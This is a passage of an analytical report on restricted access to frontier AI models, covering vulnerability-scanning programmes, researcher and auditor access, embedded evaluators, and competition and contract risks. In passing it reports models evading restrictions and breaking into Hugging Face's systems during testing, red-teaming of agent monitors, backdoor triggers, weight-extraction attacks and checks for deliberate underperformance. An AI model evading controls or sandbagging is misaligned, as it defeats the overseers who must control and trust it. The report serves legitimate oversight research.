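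Anthropic's main response was to share the model's results more widely than the model itself. In August, it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan code they own and suggest patches, but could not give it other instructions. Partners would build it into security products on the same principle. This helps a small firm that wants to fix its own software, but it is less useful to a researcher who needs an exploit to prove that a flaw is dangerous. It also came four and a half months after the launch, when more than half of the head start had passed.

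In October, Anthropic launched a free scanning service for open-source maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company still lacked the people to check most of its findings and had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000. Projects that join get reports immediately, without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so it offers little to those with the largest backlogs.

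### Did it prevent attacks?

The available data on real attacks do not settle the question. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws first known to have been exploited in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200, much as in the two years before. But the median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack fell from 120 days to 80. CyberScoop cautioned that it was too early to extrapolate from these trends, because Glasswing began only in April and the comparable programmes from Microsoft and OpenAI in May.

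By November, VulnCheck had found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and attackers had used two of them. One of the two was in Ghost, a program for running websites, and attackers tried it on vulnerable servers that VulnCheck keeps online as bait. Garrity took the low number of attacks as evidence that the danger had been exaggerated. It could equally mean that the repairs worked, since a flaw that users have patched is little use to attackers. The 442 also exclude flaws that nobody has published, including the thousands still waiting for a patch.

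To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know when each flaw was found, patched and first exploited, and what share of computers had installed the patch by the time of the first attack. They would also need a comparison group, such as organisations that asked for access and did not get it. Suppose attackers exploited 20 flaws in partners' products in the six months before April and 12 in the six months after, while the number for the comparison group fell from 20 to 18. The partners' number would have fallen by eight and the other group's by two, which suggests that access prevented attackers from exploiting about six flaws. This estimate would be rough because Anthropic chose partners for their importance, and attackers may have chosen targets for the same reason.

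An open-weight model now matches Mythos 5 in simulated attacks, which makes another test possible. Researchers could run the open-weight model on versions of Firefox and other programs from before the repairs, with a budget that a criminal group could afford. The head start would have mattered for the flaws the model found. If it found few of the 271 flaws in Firefox, most of those repairs probably had little effect on what attackers could do in November.

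## What does controlled access cost researchers?

Researchers can test an open-weight model without asking anyone. To test Mythos 5, they would need Anthropic's approval and would have to finish before the company changed or withdrew the model. How much this restricts them depends on what they want to find out. They may lose very little when studying how a model answers medical questions, but may be unable to study why it gives those answers.

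### What different studies need

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) divides access to a language model into five kinds: getting answers from it, training it further, inspecting its internal calculations, changing them, and knowing how the developer made it. The table shows which kinds of access common types of research require.

| Type of study | A question it might ask | Access needed |
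|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | Does the model give women worse career advice than men? | Queries and answers |
| Study of near misses | How close did the model come to a harmful answer? | The probability of each possible next token |
| Fine-tuning | Can extra training bring back a skill the developer tried to remove? | Further training, with some control over the method |
| Interpretability | Which internal calculations make the model flatter its users? | Activations, both to read and to change |
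| Training-data analysis | Did the model work out the answer or memorise it? | The training data, or a way to search it |
| Replication | Does last year's result still hold? | The same version of the same model |

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a text. A researcher with the weights can read and change them, and can do everything else in the table except analyse the training data, which developers often keep secret even when they publish the weights. Closed developers also reveal little about their data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a score of zero on disclosure of how it acquired its data. OpenAI had named only broad sources, such as public web pages and material from partners and users.

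Auditors can't easily show that a model is safe through queries alone. Suppose an auditor sends 10,000 requests and gets no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.03%. The auditor can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.03%, but a service that handles a million requests a day could still give almost 300 dangerous answers a day. This also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones. The auditor would almost certainly miss a backdoor that only one secret phrase can trigger.

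*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to see inside the model. In one of its examples, an auditor tests whether a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. An auditor limited to queries can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the answers. Access to the model's activations (its internal numbers) also lets the auditor train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably hasn't represented the user's politics and so is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to them. This is stronger evidence than matching answers alone, though a better classifier might still succeed.

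Queries test the system people use, including its filters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats them as the minimum for an informative audit and adds that they work on any type of model and carry less risk than deeper access. Researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed also thought they could still learn a lot about model behaviour from queries, although some academics struggled to pay for enough of them to get statistically reliable results.

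### Projects that academics dropped

Bucknall and Trager counted how researchers had obtained the models in 66 AI safety papers published between 2020 and April 2023. Of the 37 papers from company laboratories, 26 used only models the researchers' own organisation had built. Of the 18 from academics, ten used only open models, five used only an API, and one used an internal model. None of the 44 papers on interpretability or on alignment (making models do what people want) relied on an API alone.

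The sample probably exaggerates the companies' share of research, because Bucknall and Trager started with papers from five AI organisations and added others that cited them. It also can't include studies that researchers gave up on, for which the interviews are better evidence. Seven of the 12 interviewees, all mainly at universities, said that access largely determined which projects they pursued. One said that without a practical way to fine-tune a model, a project on how fine-tuning changes behaviour wouldn't happen.

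Missing information can also lead researchers to the wrong conclusion or prevent them from reaching one. One author attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, but learned after publication that the developer had not trained the model this way. A research team could not isolate the effect of training models to follow instructions because it didn't know whether the two families of OpenAI models it wanted to compare had started from the same base model.

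Some security measures also make research harder. Output probabilities are useful for research, but Carlini and colleagues used them to extract a model's last layer, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Rerouting requests to another model can also spoil a measurement. A researcher who tests Fable 5's hacking skills gets answers from Opus 4.8, and has to record which model answered each request to avoid publishing a score for a mixture of the two.

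### Results that nobody can repeat

In March 2023, OpenAI gave a few days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a model for writing computer code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used it. Without the model, nobody could rerun those experiments. Losing Codex would also prevent researchers from comparing it with later models that OpenAI had built on it, to see what the additional training had changed. After complaints, OpenAI kept Codex available to researchers through an access programme. Most of the damage was therefore avoidable, but researchers still needed OpenAI's permission to check published work.

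A provider can also change a model without changing its name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. On a test of identifying prime numbers, the March version scored 84% and the June version 51%. They traced part of the drop to the June version responding less well to instructions to reason step by step, so the scores alone do not show that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics. They could make the comparison only because OpenAI still offered both versions.

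A provider can prevent much of this trouble by keeping dated versions available for years, though this takes computing power and staff time. Researchers who download a model don't need the provider to do this. Solaiman and colleagues note that anyone who runs a model locally can keep using the same version.

### Permission to look for faults

People who test safeguards have to behave like attackers. They try forbidden requests, vary the wording and use several accounts, all of which a provider may flag as misuse. Midjourney banned several of the artist Reid Southen's accounts while he was testing whether its image generator reproduced scenes from films. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, so anyone who tests those safeguards without a special arrangement has to pay for them.

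In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws. Companies would also protect these researchers from account suspension, for instance by letting universities approve them in advance or by having an independent body review appeals. Longpre and colleagues thought companies' own access programmes were an inadequate substitute because they reached too few kinds of researchers, had too little funding and were not independent of the companies' interests.

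Approving researchers in advance largely addresses the objection that attackers would pose as researchers to claim a safe harbour, and a provider could still suspend an approved researcher who attacked other people's systems. But a company's promise binds only that company, and legislators have not provided wider protection. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten US state bills on advanced AI and found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of them. The Michigan bill would require large developers to treat a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk. That duty would give developers a reason to block anything that looks like an attack, including a researcher's scan of a system they have permission to test.

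### Research at a distance

The simplest remedy is a better API. Bucknall and Trager recommend a "research API" that offers output probabilities, fine-tuning, stable versions, more information about training, and groups of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. Shevlane had proposed something similar. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests that governments could require developers of widely used models to let outsiders study them. Programmes such as Daybreak already give vetted users fewer refusals, but this doesn't make it easier to examine a model's internals.

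The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded US project led from Northeastern University, shows that researchers can study a model's internals remotely. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which activations to read or change. The project's servers, which already have the model loaded, run the program and return the results. This lets many people share one copy of a large model. The service was designed to solve the problem of expensive hardware for researchers using open-weight models. A closed developer that copied it would also have to stop users from stealing the weights.

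Such theft could be easy, because a researcher who can see both a layer's inputs and its outputs can often solve for its weights, much as with the simple loan-scoring model. A provider could return only a summary, such as how often a classifier guessed correctly, which reveals far less. But exploratory research often starts with the raw numbers, before researchers know which summary to ask for.

Researchers could also send their code to the provider, as Shevlane suggested. Casper and colleagues describe a scheme in which auditors use full access to a mock model and mock data to develop a test, which the developer then runs on the real model. The auditors can debug their code without seeing anything secret. The developer still has to check that the results don't leak the weights, and could use this check as an excuse to reject an embarrassing test. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a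 process for settling disputes over particular requests.

Outside researchers who need raw access can work with a model's weights in a secure room at the developer's premises, on machines that prevent them from taking a copy. They would lose time to travel and security checks, and the developer would have to pay for the room and supervise the visitors. This is practical for an audit of one important model but not for thousands of doctoral students.

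### Evaluators inside the companies

Even full access to a finished model reveals little about what a company did while developing it. In July 2026, OpenAI models evaded restrictions during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It calls for embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to its internal systems and staff.

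*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early trials. In March 2026 one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

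Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR would get "employee-like access". Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Two of them published their terms: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

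| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models and selected internal safety tests |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
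| Other limits on publication | No company veto | Limits on using what employees say | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's limits on what Apollo may publish. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from the system's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

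Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce can't tell the public its results about internal models, which outsiders have no other way to test. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI also approves the individual evaluators and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomed the work but thought it fell short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September. Mowshowitz likened Goodfire's part, which mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, to contract work.

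A report from November shows how much a company can remove from outside research if it has the right to redact, even without a veto. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the important evidence it had to leave out, but readers can't check the reasoning that relied on that evidence.

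Critics doubt that such evaluators are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

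METR takes no payment for its assessments, which removes one source of pressure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. This public disagreement is good evidence that METR will publish unwelcome judgements. The complaint about authority still stands, because METR depends on Anthropic's continued consent and cannot make the company act. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months, a narrow right to redact, and a procedure for taking serious unresolved concerns to the board and eventually to a government body.

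Embedding researchers in a company also serves very few people, and they mostly investigate whether that company is managing its risks. A linguist who wants to know how models represent grammar has no place in such a team. Other scientists also cannot repeat the team's experiments. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considered expertise and repeatable tests important, as well as access.

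| Route | Depth | Who can stop the study | Main cost | People it can serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher programme | Queries, perhaps probabilities and fine-tuning | The provider | Usage fees, or credits from the provider | Many |
| Remote interpretability service | Activations | Whoever runs the service | Shared servers, plus protection against theft if the model is closed | Many |
| Running an outsider's code | Potentially everything, but only through approved results | The provider | Checking each program and its results | Some |
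| Secure room | Potentially everything in the model | The provider | Premises, travel and supervision | Few |
| Embedded evaluators | The model and the company's own practices | The provider, unless a law or contract prevents it | Months of expert work | Very few |
| Open weights | Everything in the model, but often not its training data | Nobody, once the weights are public | Hardware | Anyone who can afford the hardware |

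### Are slightly older models good enough?

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only some months, so researchers can study a recent model in depth without anyone's consent. Many questions, such as how models store facts or how easily fine-tuning removes safeguards, don't require the most capable system. Findings can also carry over to closed models. Casper and colleagues note that researchers used open models to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models made without any company involvement, while those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were done in partnership with the companies.

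Older models are a poor substitute when the ability under study has only just appeared. Seven of the 12 researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed raised this problem. One wanted to study how models keep track of names that stand for other words. GPT-4 could do this easily, but the large open models of the time struggled, so there was little point in studying the mechanism in them. The problem recurs with each advance at the frontier. If an open model matches a closed one after seven months and a study then takes three, the results arrive ten months after people began using the closed model.

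An open model also can't substitute for a particular company's product. Studying Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't show how often Fable's classifiers wrongly refuse biologists, or whether Anthropic monitors its internal agents properly. Queries may be enough to study a filter on a public product, but checking internal monitoring requires access inside the company.

Researchers also use models as assistants, and restricted access can leave outsiders with weaker models than a company's own staff have. *Model access for third-parties* calls this the "model access gap" and argues that closing it should be a top priority for people who work on AI safety outside the companies. Otherwise the companies could pull ahead in safety research even on questions that outsiders are free to study.

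Hardware also remains a barrier. A model the size of Kimi K3, at about 2.8 terabytes, needs at least 35 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights. Solaiman and colleagues price such a processor at $25,000, so 35 would cost $875,000 before servers and electricity. Renting computers or sharing a remote service lowers the cost, but a small university department may still find it easier to pay for queries to a closed model. The supply of strong open models also depends on a few companies, several of them Chinese, continuing to publish their weights.

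## What does controlled access do to competition and to customers?

Many firms build products on a model that runs on another company's computers, and that company often sells a similar product. For example, a coding tool may use Claude while Anthropic sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. Because the provider controls access to the model, it can charge its competitors more, limit their use, give them new models late or stop selling to them.

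A provider can harm competitors without refusing them access, through what economists call a margin squeeze. Suppose an independent firm sells a coding tool for $20 a month and pays a provider $12 per user for the model. The provider sells its own tool, also for $20, and spends $6 per user on computing. If the provider raises the price of the model to $18, the independent firm has $2 per user left for staff and everything else, while the provider has $14.

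Telephone networks gave their owners similar power over smaller phone companies. AI providers also have a safety reason for treating some customers differently from others, but outsiders can rarely check it because the evidence is in private logs and unpublished tests.

Controlled access can harm firms in different ways. Rival developers may be unable to use the strongest models to build their own. Firms that build on a model can lose access to it. Even a firm that has no dispute with the provider can lose business because a competitor got the model first.

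### Terms that forbid building a rival

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard business agreement bars customers from using its models' answers to develop competing AI models, with some exceptions. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* contains a similar ban. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, its contract for American schools, is broader and forbids using Claude "to build a competing product or service". ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, quotes the same clause from Anthropic's commercial terms.

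Read literally, this clause covers much more than distillation. A firm that had Claude write the code for a rival chatbot would break it, even if the firm never trained a model on Claude's answers. Anthropic has not enforced the clause that strictly, since it has sold Claude to coding tools that compete with Claude Code. But customers cannot know how long this will last. *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay credited to ChatGPT-6, points out that a start-up has to judge which uses are allowed before it knows whether its supplier agrees.

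Providers have a reasonable case for banning some competing uses of their models. Training a leading model is expensive, and a competitor who can copy much of its skill cheaply has less reason to pay for its own research. If copying were unrestricted, developers might invest less or keep their best models to themselves. But a carmaker can buy a rival's car and take it apart, and people still invest in cars. A ban on training with a model's answers addresses the copying problem, while a ban on every competing product also protects the provider from competitors who copied nothing.

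A would-be rival gains little by switching providers when the major ones all have similar terms. The main way around those terms is to use an open-weight model with a permissive licence, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### Customers that lost access

In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the coding firm Windsurf's direct access to its Claude 3 models. DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude* quotes Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complaining of "less than five days of notice". Windsurf had been willing to pay for the capacity, but OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the firm for $3 billion. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed this was the main reason for the cut. He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned a shortage of computing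 power.

Cognition, not OpenAI, ended up buying Windsurf, which could then offer all of Anthropic's models again, as davidsj noted in *Gloves off, knives out*. Windsurf had therefore lost access because of who might own it, and Anthropic did not present the decision as a safety measure.

Two months after the Windsurf decision, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reported Anthropic's explanation that OpenAI's engineers had breached Anthropic's terms by using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI described its use as standard benchmarking and safety work. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said it would still allow access for those two purposes. This exception matters because developers compare their safeguards by testing each other's models, but Anthropic decides which uses count as testing and which count as product development.

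In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than 50% owned by firms from countries where it does not sell Claude, such as China, wherever those companies operate. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic said it did this because Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and because they could use Claude to advance their own AI and compete with American and allied companies.

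TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the change could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic's willingness to risk that much suggests the security concern was sincere, though holding back future rivals could eventually be worth more than the lost revenue. The ownership rule is public and fairly easy to apply, but a design studio in Singapore with a Chinese parent company loses access regardless of what it does with Claude.

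OpenAI made a similar decision about a single customer in August 2026, when it announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, a coding tool that Elon Musk's SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. It planned to end access on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms. It cites a contract that Twitter broke after Musk bought the company, and Musk's admission under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI added that more capable models increased its responsibility for how customers used them, and it refused to supply Cursor with its next model, Astra, at all.

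Readers can check part of this explanation because Musk gave the testimony in public. But OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of misuse. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome. SpaceX now owns xAI, a competing developer, and IDC's market analysis *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the withdrawal would strengthen OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex.

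Cursor had suppliers besides OpenAI, although Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026) treated the case as a warning about relying on other companies' AI. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Shah and Kalia's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. A year earlier, Anthropic had refused to supply a coding tool that a rival might buy, but SpaceX, the rival that had bought Cursor, was also Anthropic's business partner.

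### Getting a model before competitors do

Early access to a model can be valuable even to firms that don't compete with its developer. Axios observed that advantage in cybersecurity used to come mainly from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. Microsoft and Cisco, two of the first partners for Mythos Preview, both use and sell security products.

A temporary head start can have lasting effects. Suppose two equally good security firms compete for ten new contracts a month and normally win five each. If one has a better model for seven months and wins seven contracts a month, it wins 14 more contracts than it otherwise would. If contracts last three years, the firm keeps some of those customers for almost three years after its competitor gets the same model.

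Anthropic's reason for starting with large firms was that their repairs have a wide reach. That reason applies when a partner fixes its own products, but it is weaker when the partner uses what it has learned to win business from smaller security firms. Axios also pointed out that selective access let Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from their strongest hacking models while both considered selling shares to the public.

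In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. ComplianceHub's *When Frontier Models Go Private* puts the number at roughly 20. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, argues that the government's role in choosing such partners makes participation a competitive asset. The test for which models the scheme covers is classified, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model qualifies.

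The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that trusted-partner status might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The White House finished the rules on 1 August and previewed them to selected technology companies. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked it to publish them. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. A small company may therefore discover an obstacle only after training its model, when a large company that knew the rules could have planned its release around them.

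### How competition law treats a refusal

American law generally lets a company choose its customers. In a 2004 case about the telephone company Verizon, the Supreme Court treated a duty to deal with rivals as a rare exception.

EU law goes further for dominant companies. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to let a car-charging app work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps in cars. The court held that such a refusal can be illegal, even when the app could survive without access, if the company built its platform for outside developers to use. A model sold through an API arguably fits that description. But the court also accepted security as a possible justification, so a dispute about AI could depend on whether the provider's safety reason is true. The rule applies only to dominant companies, and dominance is hard to prove while several providers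 sell similar models.

Authorities have looked harder at the links between AI and other markets. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report on partnerships and investments involving AI developers and the largest cloud companies, including Alphabet and Amazon (FTC, 2025). According to Hetzscholdt's essay, the report raised concerns that such partnerships could make it costlier to switch suppliers, affect access to computing power, and give cloud companies sensitive information that others lack. The essay also describes an interim European Commission order requiring Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp on earlier terms. That case concerned access to users rather than to a model, and the Commission had not yet made a final decision.

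Antitrust law is stricter on competitors who act together than on a company acting alone. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that users in Florida and California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they could coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

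The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law can separate genuine safety cooperation from a restraint on competition. The same difficulty would arise with controlled access. If providers share evidence about a network of fraudulent accounts, they help protect each other from fraud. If they agree to refuse the same start-up, they may leave it with no supplier, even if the refusal began with one provider's honest mistake.

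### What customers depend on

Under standard contracts, the customer bears most of the risk of losing access. The table compares OpenAI's 2025 business agreement with Anthropic's terms for schools.

| | OpenAI, business customers | Anthropic, schools |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a change in published prices | 14 days | 30 days |
| Ending the contract when the customer has broken no rule | Only in special cases, such as insolvency | On 30 days' notice |
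| Main grounds for suspension | A legal requirement, a broken rule or a security emergency | Similar, plus a material rise in Anthropic's costs or the loss of a supplier |
| Time for informal talks before arbitration | 60 days | 45 days |
| Usual limit on compensation | Fees from the past 12 months | The same, or $100 if that is more; nothing for a suspension |

ConductAtlas quotes Anthropic's commercial terms as having the same cost clause and the same refusal to compensate for suspensions. A firm that paid OpenAI $50,000 over the past year and lost $1 million in sales during a suspension could usually recover no more than $50,000, and normally none of that could be for lost profits.

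A provider may also lose control over who can use its models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disputed the order but withdrew both models because it could not reliably exclude those users, Fortune (2026) reported. The order came three days after Fable's launch, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. A customer that had moved its work to Fable that week had to move it back at once, and no promise in Anthropic's contract could have prevented this.

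Changes to a model are less dramatic but harder to notice. In its agreement, OpenAI promises to email customers if an update "materially reduces" the service. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, on 30 days' notice. But OpenAI judges what counts as material, and a small change can break a product. If a new version writes dates in a different format, for example, most users will not care, but a firm whose software reads those dates may have to fix that software. Five business days is also very little time to test a large product on another company's model.

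Monitoring creates a further problem when the provider is a competitor, because a start-up's requests, or its application for vetted access, can reveal its code, its customers and what it plans to launch. OpenAI promises to use business customers' content only to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, and it may not train on the content without permission. These limits are meaningful, and there is no good evidence that providers' product teams routinely read customers' requests, but customers cannot verify that they don't. Systems that encrypt the records with the customer's own keys offer stronger protection.

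### Could a customer detect a malicious provider?

Brundage and colleagues asked in 2018 how users could tell whether a provider was malicious. There is still no general way to tell. A provider could give one customer slightly worse answers, or slant answers about itself, and each answer would look normal.

In one known case, users found that in February 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, was instructed to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineering leader blamed an employee who had changed the instructions without approval. Hetzscholdt's essay recounts the case and argues that such interference affects everyone who asks about the subject, so a provider can mislead its critics without identifying them.

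Providers can also weaken a model openly. According to the same essay, Anthropic limited how much Fable 5.2 improved at the research most likely to speed up advanced AI development, such as designing better language models. Anthropic gave a safety reason and disclosed the limit, unlike the covert restriction it had abandoned earlier. The limit still puts outside developers at a disadvantage if Anthropic's own researchers have a version without it. METR checked whether the model secretly does bad work on such tasks, which would be worse. It found frequent refusals on a few tasks but no meaningful signs of deliberate underperformance, and acknowledged that its methods could miss sophisticated cases.

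A customer could run a simpler test by sending the same tasks from its own account and from an unrelated one. If the model normally solves 80% of the tasks and the provider has reduced this to 70% for the customer, about 290 tasks per account would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the provider has reduced it only to 78%, the customer would need about 6,500 tasks per account. The customer could therefore detect serious sabotage fairly easily but would struggle to detect a small, persistent handicap. Any difference might also come from different safeguards on the two accounts, and opening an account under another name might break the provider's rules.

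### Countries without a leading developer

Foreign governments learned in June 2026 that another state could cut off their hospitals, banks and security agencies from a model they had paid for. Some asked to join the American programmes. By June, according to Axios, Anthropic had given more than 200 companies and governments access to Mythos Preview. Participants get quick access to the strongest model but still depend on Anthropic and the US government.

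Other countries are building sovereign models, which their own institutions train and control. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released one, Apertus, in September 2025, with public weights, data and training code. Nobody abroad can withdraw it. But sovereign models are usually less capable than the leading models, and most countries still import the chips they train on. A sovereign model is therefore more a safeguard for routine work, such as translating official documents, than a replacement for Mythos 5.

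Running an open-weight Chinese model costs a country far less than training its own. A ministry could run a model the size of Kimi K3 on about $875,000 worth of processors, and nobody else could switch it off. The ministry would still rely on Chinese companies for later versions, and they may add conditions. The investor Tunguz writes that Z.ai released a smaller model freely in August 2026 but required a review before very large hosting companies could offer its flagship.

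American restrictions may strengthen these alternatives. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported that the absence of American services in China had encouraged Chinese firms to build their own. RANE, a risk-analysis company, warned in June 2026 that limits on releases and exports could hand foreign sales to Chinese developers. OpenAI also objected to making the government's access process permanent. Its objection is unsurprising because it wants to sell its models widely, but a foreign customer who has lost access once has good reason to keep a second supplier.

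### Would open release be better for competition?

Open release removes the provider's power to cut customers off, but it can strengthen other large companies. A cloud company with data centres and millions of business customers can offer an open model the day it appears, without having paid to train it. A small host first has to buy or rent processors and find customers. Z.ai's review for large hosts would make sense as a response to this advantage.

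Hosted access helps small firms that could not afford to run a model themselves. Many firms that now fear losing access to a model exist because a provider offered it to them.

Competition between providers also limits what any one of them can do. Cursor could lose OpenAI's models and still offer its users Claude and SpaceX's Grok. For that reason, The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had less leverage than it appeared to. Competition protects customers most in ordinary work, where several models are nearly interchangeable, and least when only one or two companies have a new and dangerous capability. The safety case for restricting access is also strongest for such capabilities. Competition also does little to prevent terms that suit all the providers, such as bans on building competing models.

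### Rules that could limit the damage

The easiest remedy is to publish the criteria for access. Firms can then see in advance whether they qualify, and outsiders can notice if a provider rejects a competitor that does. Anthropic's list of acceptable evidence for security firms is a good example. OpenAI's question about an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" leaves much more room for favouritism. Providers must keep some detection methods secret so that attackers cannot avoid them, but they can still publish who is eligible.

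A notice period would help firms that build on a model. Cursor had about two and a half months to prepare, while Windsurf had less than five days. The Next Web points out that European rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider but not those whose provider cuts them off, and may not cover model APIs. A law could require 90 days' notice for commercial withdrawals and let providers suspend access immediately in a security emergency. Providers might label commercial decisions as emergencies, so they should have to justify each emergency suspension to an independent reviewer within a few days.

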